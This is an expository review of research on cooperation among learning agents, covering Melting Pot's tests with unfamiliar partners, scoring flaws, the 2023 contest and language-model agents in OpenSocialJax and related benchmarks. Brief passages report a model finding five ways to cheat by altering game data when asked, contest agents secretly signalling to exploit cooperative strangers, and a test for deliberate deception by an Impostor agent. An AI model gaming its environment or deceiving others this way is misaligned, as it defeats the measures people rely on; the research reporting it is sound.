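Researchers could still measure false beliefs in Hidden Agenda, because the network that predicts roles from a Crewmate's memory indicates whom that Crewmate suspects. They could check which of the Impostor's actions make the Crewmate suspect it less, then retrain the Impostor without voting to see whether it still performs them. To test for intention, they would need to put the Impostor in a situation it had not met in training, such as one with a new kind of screen that blocks a witness's view. An Impostor that had only learned to avoid attacking near other players would keep waiting, while one that was trying to control what the witness knew would attack behind the screen.

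## Melting Pot as a test with unfamiliar partners

In Hidden Agenda, as in most experiments with the other environments, researchers analysed games among agents that had trained together. Such agents may do well because they are good at dealing with others, or only because they have adapted to one another. Lanctot and colleagues' laser-tag agents, for example, earned far less with partners from other training runs. DeepMind therefore gave Melting Pot a test that places trained agents among players they did not train with.

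### How the test works

Leibo and colleagues introduce the problem using the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival models or most of the traffic. In either case, the cars have to handle unfamiliar drivers, and their way of driving must also work if every car adopts it.

The test has four steps:

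1. Researchers train a population of agents on a substrate, for as long as they like and by any method. They may even show agents the other players' observations and rewards during training, although agents won't have this information in the test.
2. The agents stop learning. They are now the focal population.
3. The test fills some player positions with agents drawn at random from the focal population and the rest with unfamiliar background agents. Melting Pot calls this combination of a substrate and a background population a scenario.
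4. The players complete a number of episodes, and the researchers average the focal players' rewards.

Since the agents already know the map and its rules, a poor test result after good training points to the new partners as the cause. The main measure is the focal per-capita return:

R̄ = (1/m) × (E[R_1] + … + E[R_m])

Here m is the number of focal players, R_i is the total reward of focal player i in an episode, and E is the average over chance and over which agents fill the positions. The background agents' rewards do not count. Agapiou and colleagues explain that a total over all players would be useless in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where it is always zero.

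Visitor mode puts a minority of focal agents among background agents to test whether newcomers can fit in with an established group. Resident mode makes focal agents the majority and tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. Leibo and colleagues also define a universalization mode, in which copies of a single focal agent fill every position.

The table shows why the mode matters. It gives average payoffs per encounter for a hypothetical Prisoner's Dilemma in which eight players meet one another equally often, the payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1, and the background agents always cooperate.

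| Focal agents' policy | Two visitors among six background agents | Six residents with two background agents | Eight copies | Background agents' payoff in the resident test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 4.43 | 2.14 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Cooperate only with focal agents | 4.71 | 3.57 | 3 | 0.43 |

Defectors do well as visitors and badly as residents, so testing them only as visitors would give the wrong impression. But agents that cooperate only with members of their own population score at least as well as unconditional cooperators in every mode. In the resident test, they raise their own payoff by about a fifth, while the background agents lose most of theirs and the eight players together earn less. The focal per-capita return rewards this behaviour if agents can tell who belongs to their own population.

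The random draw in step 3 also penalises fixed specialists. Suppose two of seven Clean Up agents always clean and the other five always harvest. If all seven play in every training episode, the river always has two cleaners. A test that draws six agents independently will have fewer than two cleaners 45% of the time, and none 13% of the time. In universalization mode, five tests in seven would consist entirely of harvesters. Leibo and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a game about running chemical reactions, where OPRE agents did well in training and in other tests but poorly when they played with copies of themselves. A division of labour can still succeed if agents work out their roles during the episode.

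### Where the unfamiliar partners come from

Writing a new test environment normally takes about as much work as writing a new computer game. Melting Pot avoids much of this work by keeping the map and changing the players. It creates the background agents, called bots, in three stages.

The designers decide how a bot should behave, then train it with rewards that favour that behaviour. Training a bot this way is easier than the task the focal agents face, because the designers can directly reward events in the game, such as cleaning a square of river. For more complicated behaviour, they train a bot to pursue several goals and write a short program that switches between them. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only when other players are cleaning. The designers then watch each bot play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

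One Allelopathic Harvest scenario uses these bots to test whether agents will adopt an existing convention. Four focal players who prefer red berries join twelve bots that mostly plant green ones. The focal players are too few to change the field, so they do best by accepting the local convention. Köster and colleagues' agents, whose conventions stayed fixed within an episode, would probably have struggled here.

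The bots are unfamiliar only in a limited sense. Agapiou and colleagues selected the green planters from agents trained with ACB, one of the algorithms they also evaluated. These bots may therefore have been more predictable to focal agents trained with ACB than to other focal agents. The bots also represent behaviours the designers thought of, so a good score doesn't guarantee good behaviour with partners who do something else.

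### Baselines from the two releases

The enlarged suite more than doubled the number of substrates and let players in the same game have different roles, with different observations and actions.

| | First release (2021) | Melting Pot 2.0 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Substrates | 21 | More than 50 |
| Test scenarios | About 85 | More than 250 |
| Training runs per algorithm and substrate | 1 | 3 |
| Self-interested algorithms, best first | V-MPO, OPRE, A3C | ACB, V-MPO, OPRE |

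ACB is a new name for A3C, so the algorithm that came last in 2021 came first a year later. Its rise probably has little to do with social skill, because between the releases DeepMind's researchers added PopArt, a component that adjusts learning to the size of a game's rewards. This matters because all the games use the same settings, though some give a few points and others give hundreds. V-MPO already had PopArt in 2021, and Agapiou and colleagues suspect that this is why it won. They also changed the scenarios and the computing set-up between the releases, and they warn against treating either ranking as definitive.

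Leibo and colleagues (2021) also trained a prosocial version of each algorithm, which learned from the group's average reward instead of its own. In two coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well in training as their self-interested counterparts. With unfamiliar partners, they scored not much better than chance. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had only met cooperators, so they had learned to cooperate but not to protect themselves from players who didn't.

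Yet in both releases of Melting Pot, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play in Clean Up. They also performed best in Melting Pot 2.0's versions of Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and on two of the Commons Harvest maps. Their earlier failure in Stag Hunt therefore depended on the scenarios and learners used in 2021, and is not a general result about prosocial agents.

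In the 2021 tests, background agents usually earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents than with self-interested ones. In Chicken, the gain was very large but slightly unequal, because some background agents found a cooperator to exploit and others didn't. The prosocial agents' scores don't reflect these gains, because the focal per-capita return excludes what background agents earn.

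In the cooking games, players prepare and deliver dishes in a shared kitchen. No agent in the first release did better than random play in these games, even in training, and scores in the second release were still close to random. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent beat every trained agent. The bots in those scenarios were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered. Matrix games miss this kind of failure because their players can't physically get in each other's way.

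### How a score can mislead

Rewards differ so much between substrates that the researchers convert them to a common scale. For each scenario they compute

score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R is an agent's focal per-capita return, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns among all the agents compared. Two special agents are supposed to mark the ends of the scale. One acts at random. The other, called an exploiter, trains directly on the test scenario and so gets to practise with the bots that everyone else meets for the first time.

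In Coins, Agapiou and colleagues found that scores were misleadingly high because random play set the bottom of the scale. A random player keeps taking coins of its partner's colour, which makes the partner lose points, so random play earns a large negative return. Suppose it earns −200, while players who always defect earn 0 and the best agent earns 10. On a scale from random play to the best agent, the defectors would score 200/210, or 0.95, which looks like near-perfect play. When the researchers watched the agents play, they saw that none had learned to cooperate.

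The top of the scale can also be unreliable. Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which an exploiter did no better than a random agent. Five of these were in rock-paper-scissors, where they substituted a stronger exploiter. When an exploiter does this badly, the best of the ordinary agents sets the top of the scale and scores 1, even if it plays poorly.

Some exploiters failed because the bots were too strong for a beginner to learn from. Agents trained against copies of themselves had an easier start, because their opponents improved at the same pace. In Clean Up and on the open Commons Harvest map, Leibo and colleagues attribute the failures to the exploiters' selfishness. Several exploiters play together in a resident scenario, each trying to maximise its own reward, so they face the same social dilemma as everyone else. Exploiters that shared their rewards might set a better upper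 limit.

Raw returns would avoid these distortions but can't be averaged across games. It would be more informative to report the raw return beside the score, along with the return from a known behaviour such as mutual defection. Readers could then see that the agents in Coins had only stopped randomly hurting each other.

### The 2023 contest

The broadest comparison of agents on Melting Pot comes from a contest organised by researchers from DeepMind, MIT, the Cooperative AI Foundation and other institutions. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 600 people in over 100 teams competed on four substrates: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix and Territory: Rooms. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward by painting walls in their own colour. They can also break through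 walls and permanently remove one another.

The contest, hosted on AIcrowd, offered $10,000 in prizes. It scored each scenario on a scale where 0 was the worst of DeepMind's baselines and 1 was the best. The best baseline can differ between scenarios, so averaging above 1 is harder than matching any single baseline's average. The leaderboard at first used the wrong scale, which ran from random agents to exploiters. When the organisers corrected it, they wrote in AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update* that they expected the scores to change but not the ranking. A new scale can change the ranking, though, because it changes how much each scenario counts in the average.

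| Phase | Test scenarios | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public ones | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 hidden ones | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 hidden ones | 23 | 8 |

Teams could not see the hidden bots, but for ten days they received scores on the 12 practice scenarios and could adjust their agents in response. These scenarios made up almost a quarter of the final test, so that part was not entirely new. The organisers also concluded that the hidden scenarios were more similar to the public ones than intended.

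#### Rules written by hand

The winning entry did not learn at all. It consisted of hand-written programs, one for each substrate, which searched for short paths, avoided squares that opponents could hit and tried to tell teammates from strangers. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a set of programs that fits this account, from a team called Marlshmallows:

- In Clean Up, the agents lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others harvested for the rest of the episode. A cleaner went to eat when it had seen no waste for 20 steps, or when enough other players were in the water.
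- In Allelopathic Harvest, one version ate the nearest ripe berry, or turned plants red if none was ripe. It zapped any green player that came within range.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents preferred defect items. After collecting two items of the same kind, they approached the nearest available player.
- In Territory: Rooms, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. If a neighbour didn't perform the same sequence, the agent treated it as a stranger and attacked it when it could.

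Other leading teams also looked for ways to recognise their own agents. One planned to have its agents turn blue, an unpopular colour in Allelopathic Harvest, but mixed up the codes for red and blue and did poorly there. The contest rules banned communication between agents but couldn't stop them from signalling through movement and colour.

Some groups of focal agents recognised one another and used this to exploit cooperative strangers. In one Clean Up scenario, the background agents would clean if a focal agent cleaned first. The focal agents formed a line to identify one another, started cleaning to get the background agents to join in, and then left to eat apples. In Territory: Rooms, Trivedi and colleagues show two focal agents removing the only background agent and then sharing the territory.

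Trained agents also did well, including some given extra rewards for useful steps such as cleaning and some that learned from the group's total reward. One team, MeltingTeam, believed that the best policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else. Its agents couldn't tell teammates from other players in the images, so the team trained them to always cooperate, which generally earned more across the scenarios than always defecting.

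#### A contest about cooperation

The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. Their formula for social welfare adds up the rewards of all players, but the ranking counted only the focal players' rewards. Teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low ones, and Trivedi and colleagues found this problem particularly severe with hand-written programs. They had assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between the two populations, and had not anticipated that people would write rules to do it.

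The top two teams also placed highly because of excellent results on a few substrates, but they did very badly on others. The organisers concluded that future contests should rank entries on each substrate separately, use more varied scenarios and measure welfare in several ways, including the effect on background agents.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked in *Beyond the high score* which abilities the entries had. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues modelled an entry's expected score as a product of seven factors, one for each ability they studied. If a scenario required the ability, the factor was the entry's estimated strength in it. Otherwise, the factor was a "base chance" that reflected how well the entry did without such demands.

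Higher-ranked entries had clearly higher base chances, while some lower-ranked ones had more ability in reciprocity and convention following. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams gained much of their advantage where cooperation helped little. This is plausible, but a high base chance could also come from general skills such as finding apples quickly, which help cooperative agents as well. The labels were also crude. For instance, teaching and punishment appeared in exactly the same scenarios, so no analysis could separate them. The low returns of the background agents are more direct evidence that entries could win without cooperating well.

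### Axelrod's tournaments

Researchers tested strategies on unfamiliar partners long before they used spatial environments. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and played every program against every other. Tit-for-tat, among the simplest entries, won both tournaments. Leibo and colleagues cite this work as an early test of generalisation, since each program had to play with strategies written by other researchers.

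Matrix games and Melting Pot both reward adapting to different partners. Tit-for-tat cooperates with cooperators and stops when a partner defects, which is roughly what the prosocial agents of 2021 failed to learn. For the spatial version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a team in the 2023 contest wrote a more forgiving rule, under which the agent tried to cooperate until it had faced five defections and then collected defect items.

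Retaliation has less time to take effect on the map than in a long repeated matrix game. Suppose a partner cooperates until it has suffered k defections and then always defects. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, constant defection earns 5k + (n − k) over n encounters and constant cooperation earns 3n, so defecting earns more only if n is less than 2k. Matches in Axelrod's first tournament lasted 200 moves. In the eight-player version on the map, the 50-step absence after each encounter allows at most 40 encounters in an average episode, or fewer than six per partner. Some of the contest's bots tolerated three defections, so a defector might earn more than a cooperator against them.

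Even so, MeltingTeam's experience suggests that cooperation was usually the better policy, and defecting by default doesn't seem to have helped the contest's winner. Of the eight entries Trivedi and colleagues analysed, the winner did worst on the Prisoner's Dilemma. It succeeded in other games, under a scoring rule that averaged rewards over a whole team. The contest therefore gives no reason to reject Axelrod's finding that cooperative strategies can succeed among strangers.

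Programs in a matrix game can also form teams using secret signals like those in the 2023 contest. A program can open with an agreed sequence of moves, cooperate with any partner that answers with the same sequence, and defect against the rest. A group from the University of Southampton won an anniversary tournament in 2004 with programs that recognised one another in this way, some of which sacrificed their own scores to raise a teammate's.

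An agent can fail in more ways in Melting Pot than in Axelrod's tournament. Axelrod's entrants knew the payoffs, and their programs could carry out any move perfectly. In Melting Pot, an agent may fail with strangers because it misjudges them, because it has learned a skill that works only with its old partners, or because it gets in their way. The score combines all of these failures in one number. Axelrod's format gives a clearer answer to researchers who only want to know whether a strategy copes with different kinds of partner.

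### Scores since the contest

Later papers have used Melting Pot in too many different ways for their results to be ranked together. Some leave out the unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, trained and evaluated agents on the original games and gave every player the sum of all players' rewards, which removes any conflict of interest. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (October 2026) reported the best result among the methods it compared on a mining game, but it used a two-player version with a cooperative objective.

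*Bidirectional Distillation* (2025) follows the original protocol more closely. Its agents train together and then play with pre-trained background agents on five tasks, including social dilemmas. It also reports normalised returns, which depend on the chosen scale.

*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) shows the difficulty clearly. It introduces a way to stabilise learning when agents' updates conflict. The table gives some of the paper's final scores, in per cent.

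| Method | Bach or Stravinsky, Repeated | Collaborative Cooking: Circuit | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, graph version | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MAPPO, whose agents share information in training | 86.3 | 96.9 | 86.2 |
| IPPO, whose agents learn independently | 100.0 | 30.7 | 84.4 |
| COMA, an older method | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Independent learners score 84% in Clean Up, where DeepMind's self-interested baselines had done no better than chance. But the scores are scaled so that the best method in each column gets 100 and the worst gets 0. The table would look the same if COMA's agents ate almost nothing and the best agents ate only a little more. The figures support the new method's lead over its rivals on these three tasks, but they don't show that any group kept its river clean.

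Trivedi and colleagues still described Melting Pot as unsolved in 2024. For their next contest, they switched to agents based on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that few of these agents generalised well across different social situations.

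## Language-model agents in spatial dilemmas

Large language models are trained on text about fishing quotas, kitchen rotas and game theory, so they can describe a free rider before playing any game. They can also read the rules, which removes much of the slow learning that shaped behaviour in Gathering and Wolfpack. This makes them useful for testing what a spatial environment adds to a matrix game. A model that cooperates when given a payoff table might also cooperate on a map, or having to search, walk and wait might change its behaviour.

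The most detailed spatial test is OpenSocialJax, an October 2026 benchmark in which Guo and colleagues add hidden rules to Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

### Hidden rules and written notes

In the river game, OpenCleanup, agents have to work out how to make their cleaning tools. Waste comes in five colours and three shades. One tool turns dark waste into mid waste, another turns mid waste into light waste, and a separate tool for each colour turns light waste into water. There are four kinds of station, and an agent makes a tool by visiting two stations in the right order. Only the last two visits count, so an agent that visits stations 2, 0 and 3 in that order holds the pair (0, 3). Only seven of the 16 possible pairs make a tool. The game draws the recipes at random from 57,657,600 possible sets (16 × 15 × … × 10).

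In OpenHarvest, apples have up to five colours and pass through three stages of ripeness. Hidden rules determine how much reward an apple of each colour gives at each stage and how quickly it grows back if eaten at that stage. Each colour has six possible orderings of rewards and six of regrowth speeds, so five colours allow 6^10 = 60,466,176 sets of rules. An apple may give the most reward at the stage when eating it leads to the slowest regrowth.

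Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps each. The map and hidden rules stay the same across trials, but the waste, apples and agents' positions reset. At each step, a model receives a written description of its surroundings with a small map, and replies with one action and at most one edit to its notes. After each trial, it condenses the notes into a short list of lessons for the next trial. The harness, the software that connects the model to the game, separately records what the agent's own shots and meals have revealed. Agents cannot send one another messages.

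Guo and colleagues tested three closed models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna) and five open ones (Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-4B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5.3-Flash). In the main experiment, five copies of one model played together.

The agents' instructions included the rules that create the dilemmas: cleaning helps everyone, apples go to whoever reaches them first, and a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial. DeepMind's reinforcement learners had to discover these rules from their rewards, so ignorance of the rules is a much weaker explanation for the language-model agents' failures.

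### Who cleaned the river

Most models spent between a fifth and a third of the first trial testing tools. In later trials they used their recipes almost immediately. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, ate their first apple at around step 157 in the first trial and around step 47 in the later ones. Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, but the earnings of several then fell.

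To see how widely agents shared the work, Guo and colleagues calculated the effective number of cleaners:

effective number = 1 / (s_1² + … + s_5²)

Here s_i is agent i's share of the waste squares the team cleared. If the five agents clear 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 squares, the squared shares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and the effective number is about 3.3. It would be 5 if all the agents cleared the same number of squares and 1 if one agent cleared them all.

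This number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, which was still learning the recipes. A fall can mean that agents are free riding or that a few specialists are doing the job well. The number doesn't distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on the total amount of cleaning. A team that clears only 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 squares also scores 3.3. Guo and colleagues therefore compared total cleaning in the second and fifth trials.

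| Model | Total cleaning | Returns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemma 4 31B | Stayed high | Held or rose | Specialisation |
| GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Fell noticeably | Fell | Free riding |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Fell slightly | Fell | Unclear |

The agents' notes suggest how free riding spread. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent finished the second trial with 39 apples without firing at any waste, and noted that heading for the orchard had worked well. Its teammate had cleared 49 squares of waste and eaten no apples. Guo and colleagues think agents credited their apples to harvesting because they saw only their own scores and could overlook the contribution of the team's cleaning. The notes are better evidence than an explanation a model gives afterwards, because the agent rereads them at every step. Editing the notes would be a stronger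 test. If researchers deleted an agent's remark that others would clean, and the agent then went back to the river, the remark had probably influenced its behaviour.

The measure of cleaning may undercount the agents who contribute. In the agents' instructions, "clearing" a square means turning it into water, not just making it one shade lighter. If the researchers used the word in the same sense, they would count a production line of three agents as a single cleaner. Such lines did form. One GPT-6-Sol agent recorded one teammate lightening dark waste, another lightening mid waste and a third clearing what remained. Counting every change of shade would show how concentrated the work had actually become.

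### Restraint in the orchard

Every team in OpenHarvest ate the last apple before the trial was over. The agents knew that a trial lasted 400 steps, so even a well-run team would strip the trees just before the end, much like the best strategy in Janssen and colleagues' experiment with people. A team's performance therefore depends on how long it kept the trees from being stripped. Most models stripped them early in every trial and did not improve with experience.

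Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard productive for much longer. After the first trial, one of its agents wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." But the orchard lasted longest in the second trial, and its lifetime then shortened. From the third trial on, almost all of the Claude agents, which were copies of the same model, concluded that holding back would not benefit them because the others would strip the patches anyway.

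Claude's higher score also came more from timing than from conservation. The last two columns below give the average points per apple and each agent's average return per trial.

| Model | Payoffs known by the fifth trial | Apples eaten at their best-paying stage | Points per apple | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
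| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 |

Dividing returns by points per apple gives an estimate of about 16 apples eaten per trial by a Claude agent and about 14 by an agent of any other model. By this estimate, Claude's agents ate roughly 17% more apples than the average of the others, and each apple they ate was worth about 29% more. The two advantages are hard to separate completely, because an apple left to ripen also helps its neighbours grow back.

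In OpenHarvest, most language-model agents knew roughly as many of the payoffs as Claude did, but they often still ate the apples too early. A player who knows the payoffs in a matrix game can act on them at once, whereas in OpenHarvest it has to wait beside an apple that a rival may take.

### One Claude agent among four other models

In a second experiment, five models played together in one game, each controlling one agent. They were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and three of the open models (DeepSeek, GLM and the larger Qwen).

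In the mixed team, Claude did a growing share of the river cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. Claude's agent kept cleaning even after it detected that one of the others never did. Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

In the orchard, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow when it played in a team with weaker models, though it still picked them at their most valuable stage. In one game it noted, "Apples held back mostly go to others". The team stripped the trees as fast as the weaker models had on their own, and Claude's return fell to the level of its teammates'.

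Guo and colleagues describe Claude as the cooperator that bears the burden in the river game and gives up in the orchard game. The games' payoffs, rather than Claude's character, may explain both results. The study's Schelling diagrams show that the river game has the incentives of Chicken and the orchard game those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that expects no help may therefore clean the river for its own benefit, but it gains nothing by leaving apples for the others. A self-interested player could behave much as Claude did, although one could not predict from the payoffs which of the five models would end up cleaning the river.

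The diagrams came from teams of GPT-6-Luna, so Claude may have faced different incentives. The most direct check would be to replace Claude in the mixed team with a copy instructed to free ride. If that copy earned less than Claude had, self-interest would be enough to explain the cleaning.

Punishment did not save the orchard either. Agents could zap a rival, which sent it back to a starting point and stopped it from acting for 12 steps. Zapping deducted no points. In another game, Claude's agent wrote that zapping the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it.

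### How much weight the results can bear

Guo and colleagues ran each experiment on three seeds, and each seed changed both the map and the hidden rules, so differences between runs reflect both chance and how hard each world was. Claude's lead in OpenHarvest is large enough to take seriously, but the order of the models in the middle of the table is not reliable. The researchers also used different reasoning settings across models. They set Claude to medium and GLM to low, and switched reasoning off for DeepSeek because it produced excessively long answers.

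The harness recorded the effect of every tool the agents had fired and the points from every kind of apple they had eaten. It also summarised what they had seen others do and listed the effects of the actions available at each step. The experiment therefore measures how well a model uses an accurate record, and is weaker evidence of how well it would learn if it had to keep the record itself. Repeating the experiment without this help would show how much of the improvement after the first trial depended on it.

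The ban on messages matters even more for the social results, because five agents who could talk might agree on a cleaning rota or on how many apples to leave, as people did in the commons experiments. OpenSocialJax shows that these models failed to sustain the orchard without exchanging messages, but it does not show what they would do if they could make agreements.

### What an instruction to cooperate changes

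Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) had earlier put language models into Melting Pot's Commons Harvest in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*. Three agents shared a map with six apple trees. GPT-4 chose their actions, while GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflection. The models had trouble reading a grid of symbols, so the researchers described each object in words and gave its coordinates. Agents chose from broad actions such as exploring, going to a position or immobilising another player, and the software carried out the individual steps.

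The researchers told some teams to be cooperative and others to be selfish, with or without explaining what that meant in this game. They ran ten simulations of each version. Teams given neither instruction earned the most, followed by the selfish teams and then the cooperative teams.

Mosquera and colleagues trace the difference mainly to attacks. The agents instructed to cooperate seldom attacked anyone, even when an attack was the only way to stop a player from stripping a tree. But they were no more careful with the apples than the selfish agents, and were about as likely to move towards the last one on a tree. The measure of these moves is rough, because it includes cases in which the agent could not see the last apple.

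This problem can't show up in a matrix game, because one of the choices is already defined as cooperative. GPT-4 might have followed the instruction perfectly in a Prisoner's Dilemma. On the map, it had to work out which actions were cooperative, and it seems to have interpreted cooperation as not attacking. More recent models may do better, as the Claude agent's rule about the last three apples suggests.

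In another version, the researchers told every agent that one of them, Pedro, was selfish. The two agents without an assigned personality then directed 86% of their successful attacks at him, compared with the 50% expected if each had chosen randomly between its two possible targets. The models could therefore act on a reputation that the experimenters had supplied.

### Models that write the policy

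A language model can also write a program in advance that then plays the game. When Gallego tried this in Gathering, feedback about equality and peace led to programs that divided the map without fighting, with almost no change in reward. The feedback had a larger effect on reward in Clean Up, where ten agents again all ran the same program and each use of the cleaning beam deducted a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs earned the group 1.79 points per step when the feedback gave only the average reward, and 2.75 when it also included the social measures. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1.14 and 1.37.

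Gallego's explanation is that opposite mistakes can produce the same reward. Suppose a group of ten with n cleaners earns n × (10 − n) points. It earns 16 points with either two or eight cleaners, so the programmer can't tell from the score alone whether to add or remove cleaners. The social measures distinguish the two cases, because sustainability is low when too few cleaners let the apples run out early, and equality is low when too many cleaners do the work while the others eat.

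The programs differed accordingly. In one written from the reward alone, only four of the ten agents could ever clean, and each started cleaning at a fixed level of pollution. With the fuller feedback, the model wrote a program that sent more agents to the river as it became dirtier. However, each combination had only three runs, and the ranges of Gemini's results overlap.

These programs use each agent's number to decide who cleans, so no agent has to volunteer or persuade another. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which builds on the method, states that cooperation among identical programs results from joint optimisation and is not an equilibrium of self-interested agents. A test for equilibrium would switch one agent to a program that never cleans while the others kept theirs. If the switch increased that agent's reward, the arrangement would survive only because one programmer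 controlled every agent.

High social scores can also come from tampering with the game. Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it found five. The agents' programs could change the game's data as well as read it, so an agent could jump onto apples or delete the waste. Some of these attacks raised the social measures along with the reward. Gallego found no such cheating in the ordinary runs.

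### The same dilemmas without a map

Language models can fail to cooperate even in environments that don't require them to move through space. GovSim (2024), a simulation in which agents share a common resource, was an early demonstration. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, societies of language-model agents often used the resource up. The models were much older than those in OpenSocialJax, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

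Piedrahita and colleagues concluded in 2025 that reasoning models "become free-riders in public goods games". OpenSocialJax doesn't show the same pattern clearly. Claude, with reasoning switched on, cleaned more than the other models, and DeepSeek stopped cleaning when reasoning was switched off. But the models differ in too many other ways for this to count against the earlier finding. CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark of mechanisms that sustain cooperation, tests language models in dilemmas that, like public goods games, need no map.

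Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately left the map out of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They give the example of many AI assistants that share an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant knows how to use the service, but the difficulty is deciding how much to use. A map would add problems that the real situation doesn't have.

They studied three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

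- In a public-goods game, the group doubles every contribution and shares it equally.
- In a collective-risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute.
- In a common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows. If everyone harvests intensively in the first round, nothing is left for the remaining 19.

Researchers prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write either selfish strategies or ones that served the group, first in plain English and then as code. Each model produced 512 strategies for each attitude and game, for a total of 9,216. Because the strategies were code, the researchers could run groups of up to 256 players without calling a model in every round. The only information players received was how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

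When grouped with strategies from the same model, some models' strategies did substantially better than others'. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and welfare was low.

In the public-goods game, part of this effect follows from the payoffs. A contributor gives up 1 point and gets back 2/n in a group of n. The net loss is 0.5 points in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64, although the group as a whole gains 1 point either way. The result is a reasonable warning about large anonymous groups, but it doesn't separate the effect of group size from that of a stronger incentive not to contribute.

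None of this shows whether a model that cooperates in a matrix game also cooperates in a spatial one, and no known study has run a matched test. Comparing published scores is a poor substitute. In *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 24 games without a map, GPT-5.1 scored 93 for its behaviour in a public-goods game and 94 in a common-pool game. GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna free rode in OpenCleanup and depleted the orchard in OpenHarvest. The models, instructions and measures differed as well as the map, so these results do not show that the map caused the difference.

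A matched test could start from the returns that Guo and colleagues measured. The same model would play in three versions of the river game:

1. In the table version, five players see the measured payoffs and choose whether to clean in each of five rounds, with neutral names for the choices.
2. In the open map version, they play on the map but know all the tool recipes from the start.
3. In the full version, they have to discover the recipes as well.

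If agents cooperated less on the open map than in the table version, that would suggest they have trouble with moving, timing their actions and working out what counts as cooperation. If they cooperated even less in the full version, that would suggest the hidden rules also reduce cooperation. All three versions would need the same notes and the same ban on messages.

### From grids to conversation

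The organisers of the 2023 Melting Pot contest replaced the grid with text for their 2024 contest. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, published in December 2025, describes the 2024 contest. Agents said in words what they wanted to do, and a Game Master decided what happened, told the players and calculated their scores.

Like Melting Pot, the contest separated the environment from the unfamiliar players in it, and tested agents both as residents and as visitors. In four of its five settings, players had to agree on a pub, haggle over fruit, decide whether to join a strike, or negotiate an alliance between villages. In the fifth, a reality show, they talked before playing a matrix game (Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt).

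Language lets players make promises, bargain, gossip and persuade others to join them, which the grid agents could not do. For example, a worker can explain why everyone should strike, and an organiser can tell a strikebreaker which rule they have broken.

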